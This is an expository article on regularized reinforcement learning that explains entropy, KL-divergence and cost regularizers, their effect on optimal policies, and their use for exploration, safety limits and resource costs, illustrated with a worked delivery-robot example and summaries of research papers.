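# Regularized reinforcement learning: building exploration, safety and resource constraints into a policy

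## What regularized reinforcement learning is and why it is used

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. In regularized reinforcement learning, the program maximizes that reward minus a weighted penalty, called a regularizer, which depends on how the program spreads its choices over the available actions. Designers use the regularizer to give the learned behaviour a property that the reward alone would not produce, such as some randomness, obedience to a safety limit, a low running cost or closeness to behaviour that people already trust. *A Convergence Result for Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (Suttle, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the regularizer as a way for an algorithm's user to favour some ways of acting over others during the search for the best one.

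### A delivery robot as a decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. An example is a delivery robot in an office building that, at each step, has a parcel and is in one of two *states*, at the depot or in the yard. In each state it takes an *action*. From the depot it can cross the lobby, which delivers the parcel and returns the robot to the depot with a new one in a single step, or it can drive to the yard, which delivers nothing yet. From the yard it can only drive to the customer's door, which delivers the parcel and returns the robot to the depot. Each delivery earns a *reward* of 10, and everything else earns 0. In most problems the next state also depends on chance, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

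A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The *value function* V(s) is the expected discounted sum of all rewards when the robot starts in state s and follows the policy. With γ = 0.9, the value at the depot is 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100 for a robot that always crosses the lobby, about 47 for one that always goes by the yard, and about 65.5 for one that chooses between the two routes by tossing a fair coin. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the same expected sum when the robot takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. For the coin-tossing robot, the lobby has a Q-value of about 69 and the yard about 62, so a learning algorithm that compares the two will shift probability towards the lobby.

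The *occupancy measure* is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. The coin-tossing robot, starting at the depot, spends a share of 0.345 crossing the lobby, 0.345 driving out to the yard and 0.31 driving on from the yard to the door. Multiplying each share by its reward, adding the results and dividing by 1 − γ recovers the value of 65.5. Total reward is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure, and much of the theory relies on this linearity.

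### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how random the choice of action is in a given state:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy is zero when the policy always takes the same action. It is highest when all actions are equally likely, and then equals the logarithm of the number of actions. With natural logarithms, the coin toss at the depot has an entropy of 0.69, a policy that crosses the lobby 80% of the time has 0.50, and one that always crosses it has 0.

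KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log p − log q over actions drawn from p. It is zero only when p and q are the same, and it is infinite when p gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under q. The order of p and q matters, since the divergence is 0.19 from the 80/20 policy to the coin toss but 0.22 from the coin toss to the 80/20 policy. When q is uniform over the actions, KL(p ‖ q) equals the maximum entropy minus the entropy of p, so a penalty for departing from uniform choice differs from an entropy bonus only by a constant.

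Both quantities describe choices within a state. In a review of the field, *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taricco (2026) points out that a policy can be random at every state and still stay trapped in a small region of the state space. For example, a robot that tosses a coin at every junction on the ground floor has a high-entropy policy but may never reach the floor above. The entropy of the occupancy measure would reflect this confinement, unlike the entropy of the action choices.

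### The regularized value

The standard way to put such a quantity into the objective is to subtract it from the reward at every step. Zhan, Cen and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, define the regularized value of a policy as

V_τ(s) = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − τ h(π(·|sₜ)) ), starting from s₀ = s

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for the action taken at step t, and π(·|sₜ) is the list of action probabilities the policy assigns in the robot's current state. The regularizer h turns that list into a number, which is large when the policy lacks the wanted property. Zhan and colleagues let h differ from state to state, so a rule can apply only in the lobby. The positive coefficient τ sets the weight of h relative to the reward. Papers on language models usually call it β.

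Three choices of h cover most of what follows. For an entropy bonus, h is the negative entropy, so subtracting it raises the score of a random policy. For keeping the policy near a trusted reference policy, h is the KL divergence from the learned policy to the reference. For penalizing actions directly, h is the expected penalty Σₐ w(s, a) π(a|s), where w(s, a) is the penalty for action a in state s. This expected penalty is linear in the probabilities, so subtracting it is equivalent to lowering each action's reward by τ w(s, a). Entropy and KL divergence are not equivalent to a fixed change in the reward, because the penalty they put on an action depends on how likely the policy is to choose it.

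The penalty accumulates over time just as reward does, so a good policy under V_τ has to account for penalties in later states as well as the current one. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) calls the penalty a regularization cost at each stage. In terms of the occupancy measure, V_τ equals V minus τ/(1 − γ) times the average of h over the states, each weighted by its discounted share of time. The coin-tossing robot spends a discounted share of 0.69 of its time at the depot, where its entropy is 0.69. It has no choice to make in the yard, so its entropy there is 0. With an entropy bonus and τ = 1, its value rises from 65.5 to 70.3. The robot that always crosses the lobby gets no bonus, and its value stays at 100. The effect of τ depends on the scale of the reward. A coefficient of 1 has little effect when each delivery earns 10, but it would have a large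 effect if each earned 0.1.

### Three reasons for adding a penalty

Zhan and colleagues give three motives for regularization, the oldest of which is exploration. A learner gathers evidence only about actions it takes. If a crowd blocks the lobby on the robot's first few attempts, the learning algorithm may move all the probability to the yard, and the robot then collects no data that could correct the mistake. An entropy term penalizes a policy that concentrates its choices so early. In *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) still put this motive first and count regularization among the fundamental design principles of reinforcement learning.

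The second reason to use regularization is to enforce safety and operational limits. Zhan and colleagues mention industrial robot arms and self-driving vehicles, for which some actions may be strictly forbidden in some states. The regularizer can then be an indicator function, which is zero when the policy satisfies the constraint and infinite otherwise, or a log barrier, which grows without bound as the policy approaches the limit.

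The third is resource use. Two actions in the same state may differ greatly in energy, wear or money, and the designer wants the policy to balance these against reward. Suppose that crossing the lobby involves a lift and uses 6 units of energy, that the yard route uses none, and that τ = 1. Each lobby crossing then nets 4 instead of 10, and the regularized value of always using the lobby drops from 100 to 40. The value of the yard route stays at 47, so the best policy switches from the lobby to the yard, although the reward for a delivery is unchanged.

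### From an entropy bonus to a general theory

The exploration motive goes back at least to *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Williams and Peng, 1991). Its learners had no states to move through. Each proposed a point, received the value of a function there, and adjusted its probabilities to find the function's highest values. The paper tested several variants of REINFORCE, a family of algorithms that make well-rewarded choices more likely, on functions that Ackley had studied earlier. One variant, which also maximized entropy, performed especially well on the tasks with a more hierarchical structure. This evidence comes from simulations on a handful of functions, where randomness was only a means of finding the optimum.

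Over the next quarter of a century, researchers used entropy and KL terms in many settings and for different reasons. *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Neu, Gómez and Jonsson, 2017) sorts this work into two groups. The first changed the equations that define values, to make exploration safer, to add sensitivity to risk, or to model people who decide imperfectly. The second added entropy terms to algorithms that search directly over policies. The paper connects the two by writing the problem in terms of the share of time spent on each state and action. Reward is linear in those shares, as in the robot's sum above, and the regularizer is a convex function of them, meaning that the penalty for a blend of two distributions is never more than the same blend of their penalties. Maximizing a linear function minus a convex one is a well-understood problem in which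 every local maximum is also a global maximum.

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, used a different method to cover a wider class of penalties. They subtracted the regularizer inside the Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it, and showed that the altered equation keeps the properties that make ordinary value calculations converge. Several well-known algorithms are special cases or close variants of this method, including soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic, which both use an entropy bonus. The theory requires the regularizer to be strongly convex, meaning curved everywhere by at least some fixed amount, which guarantees a single best policy.

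A fixed penalty for each action, used to limit resource use, has no curvature, so it does not meet that condition. Zhan and colleagues require only convexity and allow functions with kinks and jumps, which extended the theory to cover safety and resource constraints as well as exploration.

### Penalizing the policy and penalizing the step

Some algorithms use KL divergence in a second way that looks almost identical on paper and has a different effect. Learning proceeds through a series of policies π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, and the algorithm may penalize each new policy for its distance from the one just before it. Chen and colleagues write both kinds of penalty into a single update. In each state, the new policy πₖ₊₁ is the distribution p that maximizes

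Σₐ p(a) Qₖ(s, a) − τ h(p) − (1/η) D(p ‖ πₖ)

where Qₖ is the current estimate of the regularized Q-values, D is a measure of distance such as KL divergence, and η is the step size. This is the form of a method called policy mirror descent. The term τh(p) belongs to the objective, and it is still there when learning ends. The distance term is zero whenever the new policy equals the old one. Once the policy stops changing, it has no influence on which policy is best.

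The robot example, with the energy charge removed again, shows the difference. In the first case, training starts from the coin toss, leaves out τh, computes the Q-values exactly at each round, and puts a weight of 10 on the KL divergence from the new policy to the previous one. The probability of crossing the lobby rises from 0.5 to 0.67, then 0.81, then 0.91, and approaches 1, which is the policy that earns the most reward. In the second case, the objective has a regularizer that puts the same weight on the divergence from a fixed reference, the original coin toss. The probability then settles at about 0.67, however long training lasts, and the value in deliveries is about 75 instead of 100. The two cases use the same divergence formula and differ only in its second argument.

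Consistent with the arithmetic, Geist and colleagues state that a fixed regularizer changes the optimal policy, while penalizing divergence from the previous policy slows the move towards the greedy choice but keeps the original optimum as the target. Their guarantee covers the average shortfall over all rounds, and they left open how fast the latest policy improves. Neu and colleagues similarly showed that an exact version of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a widely used algorithm from 2015 that limits the KL divergence between successive policies, converges to the optimal policy. Its inventors had claimed only steady improvement, which could end at an inferior policy.

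The word "exact" matters in that sentence, as an experiment in the same paper shows. Neu and colleagues placed a learner on a grid with prizes of 5, 50 and 200, the larger ones farther from the start, and let it build its model of the grid from its own experience over 500 rounds of 500 samples. Under very strong regularization, no method reached even the prize of 50. Under very weak regularization, every method settled too early on the 50. At intermediate strengths, every method occasionally found the 200 except the one with both a fixed coefficient and a fixed uniform reference. The experiment used only one small grid, and Neu and colleagues warn that the comparison may not extend to other variants of the algorithms. Still, it qualifies the claim that a penalty on the step affects only speed. When a learner must build its model from experience, the size of its steps also affects what it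 discovers, so an algorithm that reaches the right policy in theory can settle on a worse one in practice.

### Training aid or part of the goal

Adding a regularizer to the objective usually changes which policy is best. The *regularized optimum* is the policy that is best on reward and regularizer together, and the *unregularized optimum* is the policy that is best on the training reward alone. The *regularization error* is the training reward lost by using the regularized optimum instead of the unregularized one. For the robot with the energy charge, this error is about 53 out of a possible 100.

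Whether the yard route is a mistake depends on why the designer added the charge, even though h, τ and the optimal policy are the same in either case. If the 6 units represent electricity that the building's operator pays for, the charge is part of the goal and should stay. The yard route is then correct, and counting deliveries is the wrong way to judge it. If an engineer added the charge to make the robot try the yard during training, the same policy is a failure. The robot delivers a parcel every second step when it could deliver one every step, and the engineer should have removed the charge once the robot had seen enough of the yard.

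Research papers often adopt one reading without discussing the other. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) introduces the entropy term as a way to encourage exploration, then examines how well the regularized problem approximates the unregularized one. That is the right question for a training aid, but it would be an odd one for the safety and cost motives of Zhan and colleagues, because a policy that breaks the safety limit or ignores the cost is not a suitable standard for comparison.

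The mathematical form of a penalty does not determine its role either. Entropy is the usual example of a training aid, but it has another role in inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Many rewards and policies fit the same demonstrations, and maximizing entropy picks the distribution that fits them with the fewest further assumptions. Taricco describes entropy in this setting as a modelling assumption about ambiguity. Phasing it out during training would imply more knowledge of the expert than the demonstrations support.

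A single term can also serve both purposes. For example, the designer of a system that proposes delivery routes to human dispatchers might want random choices during training, so that the system tries many routes, and some variety in the finished system, so that the dispatchers have alternatives. One coefficient then controls both, and a value that works well for training may not give the right amount of variety in the finished system.

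## How the form of the regularizer decides what the optimal policy looks like

The coefficient τ sets how strongly a regularizer acts, but the regularizer's effect on the policy depends on the shape of h. With the same Q-values and τ, one regularizer gives every action a positive probability, another gives poor actions zero probability, and a third moves all the probability to a different action. The shape of h also limits which goals a designer can express through a regularizer.

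### The regularized Bellman equation

Without a regularizer, the best achievable value of each state satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over chance. The maximum runs over single actions. Running it over probability distributions instead gives the same answer, since the expected Q-value of a distribution is a weighted average and cannot exceed its largest term. The version with distributions has room for a regularizer. Separating the first step from the sum that defines V_τ leaves the expected Q-value of the current choice minus τh for the current state, and maximizing over that choice gives the regularized Bellman equation:

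V(s) = max over p of [ Σₐ p(a) Q(s, a) − τ h(p) ]

V is now the regularized value, so Q(s, a) includes the penalties of later states. It excludes the current state's penalty, because h depends on the whole distribution p and Q(s, a) is the value of one action already taken.

A regularizer's value in later states can change the choice in the current one. With a weight of 10 on the KL divergence from a coin toss, the delivery robot crossed the lobby with probability 0.67. An entropy bonus with the same weight gives 0.77. At the depot, the two regularizers differ only by the constant log 2, which cannot directly affect the choice there. But the entropy bonus adds this constant, about 6.9 after weighting, at every visit to the depot and never in the yard, where the robot has only one action. The lobby route returns the robot to the depot sooner, so the robot receives the extra reward more often.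 An entropy bonus and a penalty for departing from uniform choice therefore lead to the same policy only when every state offers the same number of actions.

To solve the equation, an algorithm can start from any guess for V, compute the right-hand side in every state, and repeat with the result. Geist and colleagues prove that this update is a *contraction*, meaning that the largest gap between any two guesses after the update is at most γ times the gap before it. This holds because raising every Q-value by the same amount raises the maximum by exactly that amount, and raising only some of them never lowers it. If two guesses for V differ by at most 10 in any state and γ = 0.9, the resulting Q-values differ by at most 9, and so do the new values. After another update, the gap is at most 8.1. Repeating the update therefore converges to a single solution from any starting guess, and the distributions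 that attain the maximum in each state make up an optimal policy.

This guarantee assumes that the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and action. In large problems, it often approximates the Q-values by weighted sums of a few features and replaces the result of each update with the nearest such sum. Xi, Garcia and Momčilović (2025), in *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that the update and the replacement together need not be a contraction under any measure of distance, so the values may diverge. Their algorithm adjusts two sets of weights at different speeds and provably approaches a stationary point, where small adjustments no longer reduce the error, though a better approximation may exist.

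### The convex conjugate and its gradient

The maximum in the regularized Bellman equation takes a list of Q-values and returns one number. Mathematicians call this function the *convex conjugate* of τh. It plays the part of the ordinary maximum, with the corners rounded off when h is curved. For an entropy bonus it has the formula

τ log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a) / τ )

Suppose a state has three actions with Q-values 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and τ = 0.5. The ordinary maximum is 1.0 and the conjugate is 1.296. Of this, 0.851 is the expected Q-value of the best distribution and 0.445 is its entropy bonus.

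The gradient of the conjugate, which lists how fast the conjugate rises as each Q-value rises, equals the optimal distribution over actions. This is because a small increase in one Q-value raises the expected Q-value in proportion to that action's probability. The increase also shifts the optimal distribution slightly, but the shift has no first-order effect on the conjugate because the distribution was already at the maximum. In the example, raising the first Q-value by 0.001 raises the conjugate by 0.000554, and the optimal probability of the first action is 0.554.

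Given the conjugate, an algorithm can therefore compute the policy by differentiation, without a separate search. Without a regularizer, differentiation gives probability 1 to the best action and 0 to the others, but it fails at a tie because the maximum has a kink there. A strongly convex h removes the kink. Xi and colleagues also list a bound, inversely proportional to τ, on how fast the policy can change with the Q-values. Suppose estimation errors change the Q-values of two actions from 1.0 and 0.8 to 0.89 and 0.91. An unregularized policy switches entirely from the first action to the second. The policy with the entropy bonus lowers the first action's probability from 0.554 to 0.453 and raises the second's from 0.371 to 0.471.

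*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) and *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) show that conjugates also connect regularization with planning for worst-case rewards. This connection matters when the training reward is only a proxy.

### Four regularizers in one state

The table shows how much the optimal policy for the same three actions depends on h. The Q-values stay at 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and τ stays at 0.5. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

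| Regularizer | h(p) | Optimal distribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | Σₐ p(a) log p(a) | p(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/τ) | 0.554, 0.371, 0.075 |
| Tsallis entropy, index 2 | Σₐ p(a)² − 1 | p(a) = (Q(a) − λ)/(2τ), or 0 if that is negative | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| KL divergence to the reference (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | Σₐ p(a) log(p(a)/p_ref(a)) | p(a) ∝ p_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) | 0.363, 0.243, 0.393 |
| Linear cost of 1 on the first action | Σₐ w(a) p(a) | everything on the action with the highest Q(a) − τw(a) | 0, 1, 0 |

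All four rows follow from the same condition, that moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve an optimal policy. So every action with positive probability must have the same marginal value, which is Q(a) minus τ times the slope of h at p(a), and no unused action may have a higher one. The slope of h at zero probability then determines whether the policy can leave an action out.

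*Shannon entropy* is the entropy defined in the previous section. The slope of its h is log p(a) + 1, which falls without limit as p(a) approaches zero. The marginal bonus for adding probability to an action therefore grows without limit, so the optimal policy gives every action some probability, however poor the action, a property called full support. Probability falls exponentially as Q-value falls, so an action whose Q-value is lower by τ is less likely by a factor of about 2.7. At τ = 0.1, the third action in the example still has a probability of 0.00004.

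Small probabilities add up when there are many poor actions. If the state had 1,000 actions with a Q-value of 0 instead of one, the policy with the Shannon bonus would choose them almost 99% of the time. Zhan and colleagues give this concern as a reason for using *Tsallis entropy*, which still rewards some randomness but keeps the policy from spreading over too many inferior actions. Its h has a slope of 2p(a), which is zero when p(a) is zero, so the policy uses an action only if its Q-value exceeds the threshold λ, which is 0.4 here. The third action's Q-value is below 0.4, so its probability is zero. With 1,000 such actions, the two good ones would still have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

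This sparsity depends on τ as well as on the form of h. In the example, the policy uses only the first action when τ is 0.1 or less, and it includes the third when τ is above 0.9. The index specifies which entropy in a family is used, with index 1 giving Shannon entropy. In *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) knew of explicit formulas for the optimal policy only at indices 1, 2 and infinity. For other indices, an algorithm has to find λ numerically.

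Coefficients are also hard to compare between papers. Geist and colleagues and Xi and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the Tsallis formula, and with τ = 0.5 their version gives action probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* uses 1/β in place of τ, so a large β means weak regularization there, whereas in work on language models it usually means strong regularization.

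A *KL penalty* carries over the preferences of the reference policy. The third action is worthless by its Q-value, but it remains the most likely action because the reference chooses it 80% of the time. Expanding the logarithm shows that the penalty equals the Shannon regularizer plus a linear term with coefficient −log p_ref(a) on each action's probability. Its optimum is therefore the one an entropy bonus would give if τ log p_ref(a) were added to each Q-value. The adjusted values are about −0.15, −0.35 and −0.11, so the third is now the highest. The reference gives the first two actions equal probability, so their ratio stays at 1.49, as under the entropy bonus. With a smaller τ the Q-values have more influence, and below about 0.48 the first action becomes more likely than the third.

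If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, the optimal policy never uses it, however large its reward, because the penalty for any use is infinite. A reference can therefore exclude actions as well as favour them, even if its designer did not intend it. Designers can also exclude actions explicitly, with the barriers and cost budgets used for safety limits.

The *linear cost* has a constant slope, so it changes the ranking of actions without adding randomness. The penalty of 0.5 lowers the first action's value from 1.0 to 0.5, so the second action becomes the best at 0.8. The policy always takes the first action when τ is below 0.2 and always takes the second when τ is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2 the two tie, and any mixture of them is optimal.

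The forms also differ in the policy they produce when the coefficient τ is very large. Shannon and Tsallis entropy push the policy towards uniform choice, the KL penalty towards the reference, and the linear cost towards the action with the lowest cost. As τ shrinks to zero, all four lead to the action with the highest Q-value, provided that the reference in the KL penalty gives that action nonzero probability. Designers want this result if the regularizer is only a training aid. If it is part of the goal, the policy at a very large τ is more useful to examine, because it shows what the regularizer favours by itself.

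### Random policies as unique optima

A linear regularizer is equivalent to a lower reward for the actions it penalizes, so it doesn't let a designer express anything that the reward couldn't. Keeping the penalty separate may still help with bookkeeping, since the designer can then report it alongside the reward.

A strictly convex regularizer h can make a random policy the only optimal one, which no reward on states and actions can do in an ordinary Markov decision process. Suppose a policy is optimal for some reward and in some state chooses at random between two actions. If one action had a higher Q-value, always taking it would be better, so the two Q-values must be equal. But then a policy that always takes the first action does just as well. When h is strictly convex, the penalty for the average of two different distributions is less than the average of their penalties. If two distributions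 tied for best, their average would be better than both, so only one can be best.

For any given policy and strongly convex regularizer, Jeon and colleagues construct a reward under which that policy is the unique optimum. For Shannon entropy, the reward for action a in state s is τ log π(a|s), where π is the intended policy. With τ = 0.5, intended probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give rewards of about −0.35, −0.60 and −0.80. The regularized reward at each step then equals −τ times the KL divergence from the learner's action distribution to the intended one, so it is zero when the distributions match and negative otherwise. Without the regularizer, a learner with the same rewards would always take the first action.

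Jeon and colleagues needed this result to infer rewards from an expert's behaviour. Without a regularizer, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert's behaviour, whatever the expert's aims. With a strongly convex regularizer, even a constant reward has only one optimal policy, so it no longer fits every expert. The inferred reward then depends on the regularizer. Someone who assumes Shannon entropy will in general infer a different reward from the same behaviour than someone who assumes Tsallis entropy.

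The argument that a random policy is never the only optimum assumes that the learner can see the state. Suppose a robot cannot tell two corridors apart, one with its exit on the left and the other with its exit on the right. If it always turns left, it never leaves the second corridor, but if it chooses at random each time, it eventually leaves either one. Randomness can therefore increase the reward even without the regularizer's term. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* describes this as a large advantage of regularized Q-learning in partly observed problems, because ordinary Q-learning ends with a deterministic policy. However, the regularizer does not guarantee the right amount of randomness, because that amount depends on the corridors and the designer chose h and τ without reference to them.

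### Regularized objectives among other ways of stating a goal

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares regularized reinforcement learning with 16 other ways of specifying an objective. It treats an objective as a ranking of policies from best to worst. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ranking that the other can. The regularized objective is the expected discounted sum of rewards minus αF(π(s)), where F can be any function of the action probabilities in the current state, convex or not. F is the same in every state, so in that respect this class is narrower than the state-dependent regularizers of Zhan and colleagues.

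Regularized objectives are strictly more expressive than plain rewards. Setting α to zero recovers every plain reward, and some regularized rankings have no equivalent in plain rewards. Regularized objectives are in turn strictly less expressive than arbitrary functions of the occupancy measure. With several better-known alternatives they are incomparable, meaning that each side can express rankings that the other cannot:

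- *reward machines*, which keep a limited memory of what has happened and change the reward accordingly;
- *linear temporal logic*, which scores a history 1 or 0 according to whether a formula such as "never enter the yard" is true of it;
- *limit-average rewards*, which count only the average reward per step in the long run;
- *outer nonlinear rewards*, which apply a further function to the expected total, for example to give full marks to any policy that passes a threshold.

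Suppose a robot chooses once between two equally good doors, and its designer prefers a coin toss to always using the same door. An entropy bonus produces this ranking. Reward machines, temporal logic and limit averages cannot, because each scores complete histories and then averages the scores. The average for a coin toss is halfway between the scores of the two doors, so it cannot exceed both. This argument does not apply to outer nonlinear rewards, for which Subramani and colleagues give a separate proof.

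Conversely, when choices depend on each other, a reward machine can express some preferences that a regularizer h applied to each state separately cannot. Suppose a robot alternates between two junctions and people want it to keep to the same side at both, whether left or right. For deterministic policies, the reward and the regularizer both add up contributions from each junction separately. The scores of left-left and right-right therefore have the same sum as the scores of left-right and right-left, so the two consistent policies cannot both rank above the two inconsistent ones, whatever h is. A reward machine can reward a match because it stores the last side taken.

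The extra expressive power may not be worth having. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, they amount to maximizing an expected score. One condition, independence, requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third gamble. It implies that if two doors are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is exactly as good as picking either. An entropy bonus violates independence because it makes the coin toss better. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that someone who accepts these conditions might see little benefit in objectives that go beyond scoring complete histories.

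How much this objection matters depends on why the regularizer is there. If it is a training aid that later fades, violating independence matters little, because nobody claims that the regularized ranking expresses real preferences. A designer who keeps the bonus as part of the goal needs a reason to value the spread of choices itself. One reason could be that a thief may study the robot's habits, and the model of the building doesn't include the thief. The coin toss then protects against a threat that no score for a single trip within that model reflects.

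The comparison also covers only policies that depend on the current state. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether functions of the occupancy measure remain more expressive when policies can depend on history. The comparison does not measure how hard an objective is to optimize, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general. Regularized objectives are less expressive, but with a convex h they keep a Bellman equation that standard methods can solve.

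### What a penalty on action choices leaves out

Regularized objectives are only some of the possible functions of the occupancy measure d, because h takes as input only the action probabilities in one state. Jeon and colleagues recover those probabilities by dividing d(s, a) by the total share of time spent in state s, so every regularized objective is also a function of d. But in a regularized objective, the time spent in a state only sets the weight of the penalty there. An arbitrary function of d could depend directly on the shares of time, for example by penalizing a policy for spending most of its time in one wing of a building.

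Random choices can keep a robot on one floor, as in the earlier example, and they can also spread its visits unevenly. Suppose a robot in a lobby can choose among three doors, two leading to the east wing and one to the west wing, and the wings are otherwise alike. An entropy bonus favours using each door a third of the time, which sends the robot east on two trips out of three. A designer who wanted equal coverage would have to replace the bonus with a KL penalty to a reference that uses each eastern door a quarter of the time and the western door half the time. Writing that reference requires knowing where the doors lead. In a building with hundreds of junctions, the designer may not know this before training, and the learner may be exploring to find out.

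Plain rewards can fill part of this gap. A penalty for each step in the yard discourages policies that go there, and the designer can combine it with any h. But the total penalty grows in proportion to the time spent in the yard, so it cannot represent a preference for dividing time evenly, where more time in the yard is good up to a point and bad beyond it.

States that a policy never reaches from a given starting state don't affect its score from that state. Subramani and colleagues use this fact in their proof, since two policies that behave identically in every state that either one reaches must have the same regularized value. A robot that never enters the yard gets the same score whether or not it would drive carefully there. The regularized Bellman equation still assigns a best choice in the yard, but a robot that learns only from its own trips has no data for estimating Q-values there.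 If a blocked lobby later forces it into the yard, the penalty will not have shaped its behaviour there, which will depend on how the algorithm filled in the missing values.

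## Entropy bonuses and exploration

The previous section described the optimal policies that training reaches when the Q-values are correct. To help with exploration, an entropy bonus has to affect the policy earlier, while the Q-values are still rough estimates from a few trials.

### How the bonus acts during training

A *policy gradient* method searches over policies directly. In a simple version, it keeps one adjustable number θ(a), a *logit*, for each action and sets π(a) ∝ exp(θ(a)). In every round the program samples some actions, records the rewards and moves each logit in the direction that raises the expected reward. When the task is a single choice, the slope of the expected reward with respect to θ(a) is

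π(a) ( Q(a) − V )

Here V is the average reward of the current policy, and the difference Q(a) − V is the action's *advantage*. The factor π(a) makes early success self-reinforcing. An action that does well in the first samples gains probability, and the others lose it. The program then samples the others less often, so their logits receive fewer corrections.

Suppose two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.8, and bad luck in the early samples has pushed the probability of the better one down to 0.01. The gradient of expected reward with respect to its logit is then 0.002, compared with 0.05 when the two actions were equally likely. A batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of not including the better action, in which case it provides no evidence about that action's value.

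An entropy bonus adds a second term to the slope:

−τ π(a) ( log π(a) + H )

The entropy bonus has the same effect as raising the action's advantage by τ(−log π(a) − H), which grows without limit as the action's probability approaches zero. In the example, with τ = 0.1, the bonus adds 0.0045 to the slope of 0.002, more than tripling it. This term depends only on the policy's probabilities, so it still applies in batches where the action never appears.

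The bonus is better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one, because the slope it adds also contains the factor π(a). When π(a) is one in a million, the added slope is only about 0.0000014. The bonus also balances against estimated Q-values, which may be inaccurate. If a few unlucky samples lead the program to value the better action at 0 instead of 1.0, a coefficient of 0.1 holds that action's probability at about one in 3,000, while a coefficient of 0.5 holds it at 17%. A lower estimate means the program tries the action less often and has fewer chances to correct the error, and the bonus doesn't account for how few samples the estimate is based on.

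### Varied data, smoother optimization and lasting randomness

An entropy bonus may make the data more varied. It may also make optimization easier, even for a learner that already has all the data it needs, and it may leave the final policy random. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) isolated the effect on optimization. Their learner started in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, with a smaller reward in one neighbouring corner and a larger reward in another. They computed the policy gradient exactly from the grid's known rules, so the learner collected no samples and had nothing to discover.

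Even so, about 25% of the random starting policies ended at the smaller prize. When Ahmed and colleagues added an entropy bonus and let it decay during training, none did. Both versions had perfect information, so better data cannot explain the improvement.

The shape of the objective may explain the bonus's effect. Without the bonus, the objective was almost flat around the policy that always heads for the smaller prize, and none of the small random changes that Ahmed and colleagues tried raised it. A valley of poor policies separated this policy from the one that heads for the larger prize. With the bonus, many small changes raised the objective. Mixing some randomness into the policies also created a smooth path between the two solutions, and in some cases the objective rose all the way along it.

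The second experiment used three simulated walking robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. The policy drew each movement from a normal distribution, and Ahmed and colleagues set the distribution's standard deviation σ directly instead of adding an entropy bonus. They tested the finished policies with σ = 0, so that random movements could not affect the scores. In Hopper and Walker, the more random policies learned faster and ended with average rewards 2 to 8 times as high as those of policies trained with σ = 0.1. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 10 times larger at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1. The curvature of the objective also fluctuated less in Hopper when σ was large, which would allow larger updates.

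In HalfCheetah, by contrast, random policies learned somewhat faster, but all values of σ led to similar final rewards, and σ had little effect on the curvature. The three robots have similar mechanics, so a designer could not easily have predicted which would benefit. Each average comes from five runs, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against fine comparisons. The robot experiment is also weaker evidence for smoothing than the grid experiment, because a larger σ changes the data as well as the objective.

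When an entropy bonus is only a training aid, lasting randomness in the policy is usually a drawback. Ahmed and colleagues avoided it in the grid by letting the bonus decay, and in the robots by switching off the noise at test time.

### Randomness that ignores what is unknown

Popular accounts often credit entropy with producing exploration. One line of research gives a theoretical reason to expect this by treating choosing actions as inferring which actions are optimal. Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus is equivalent to exact probabilistic inference when the environment is deterministic, and to approximate inference when it is stochastic.

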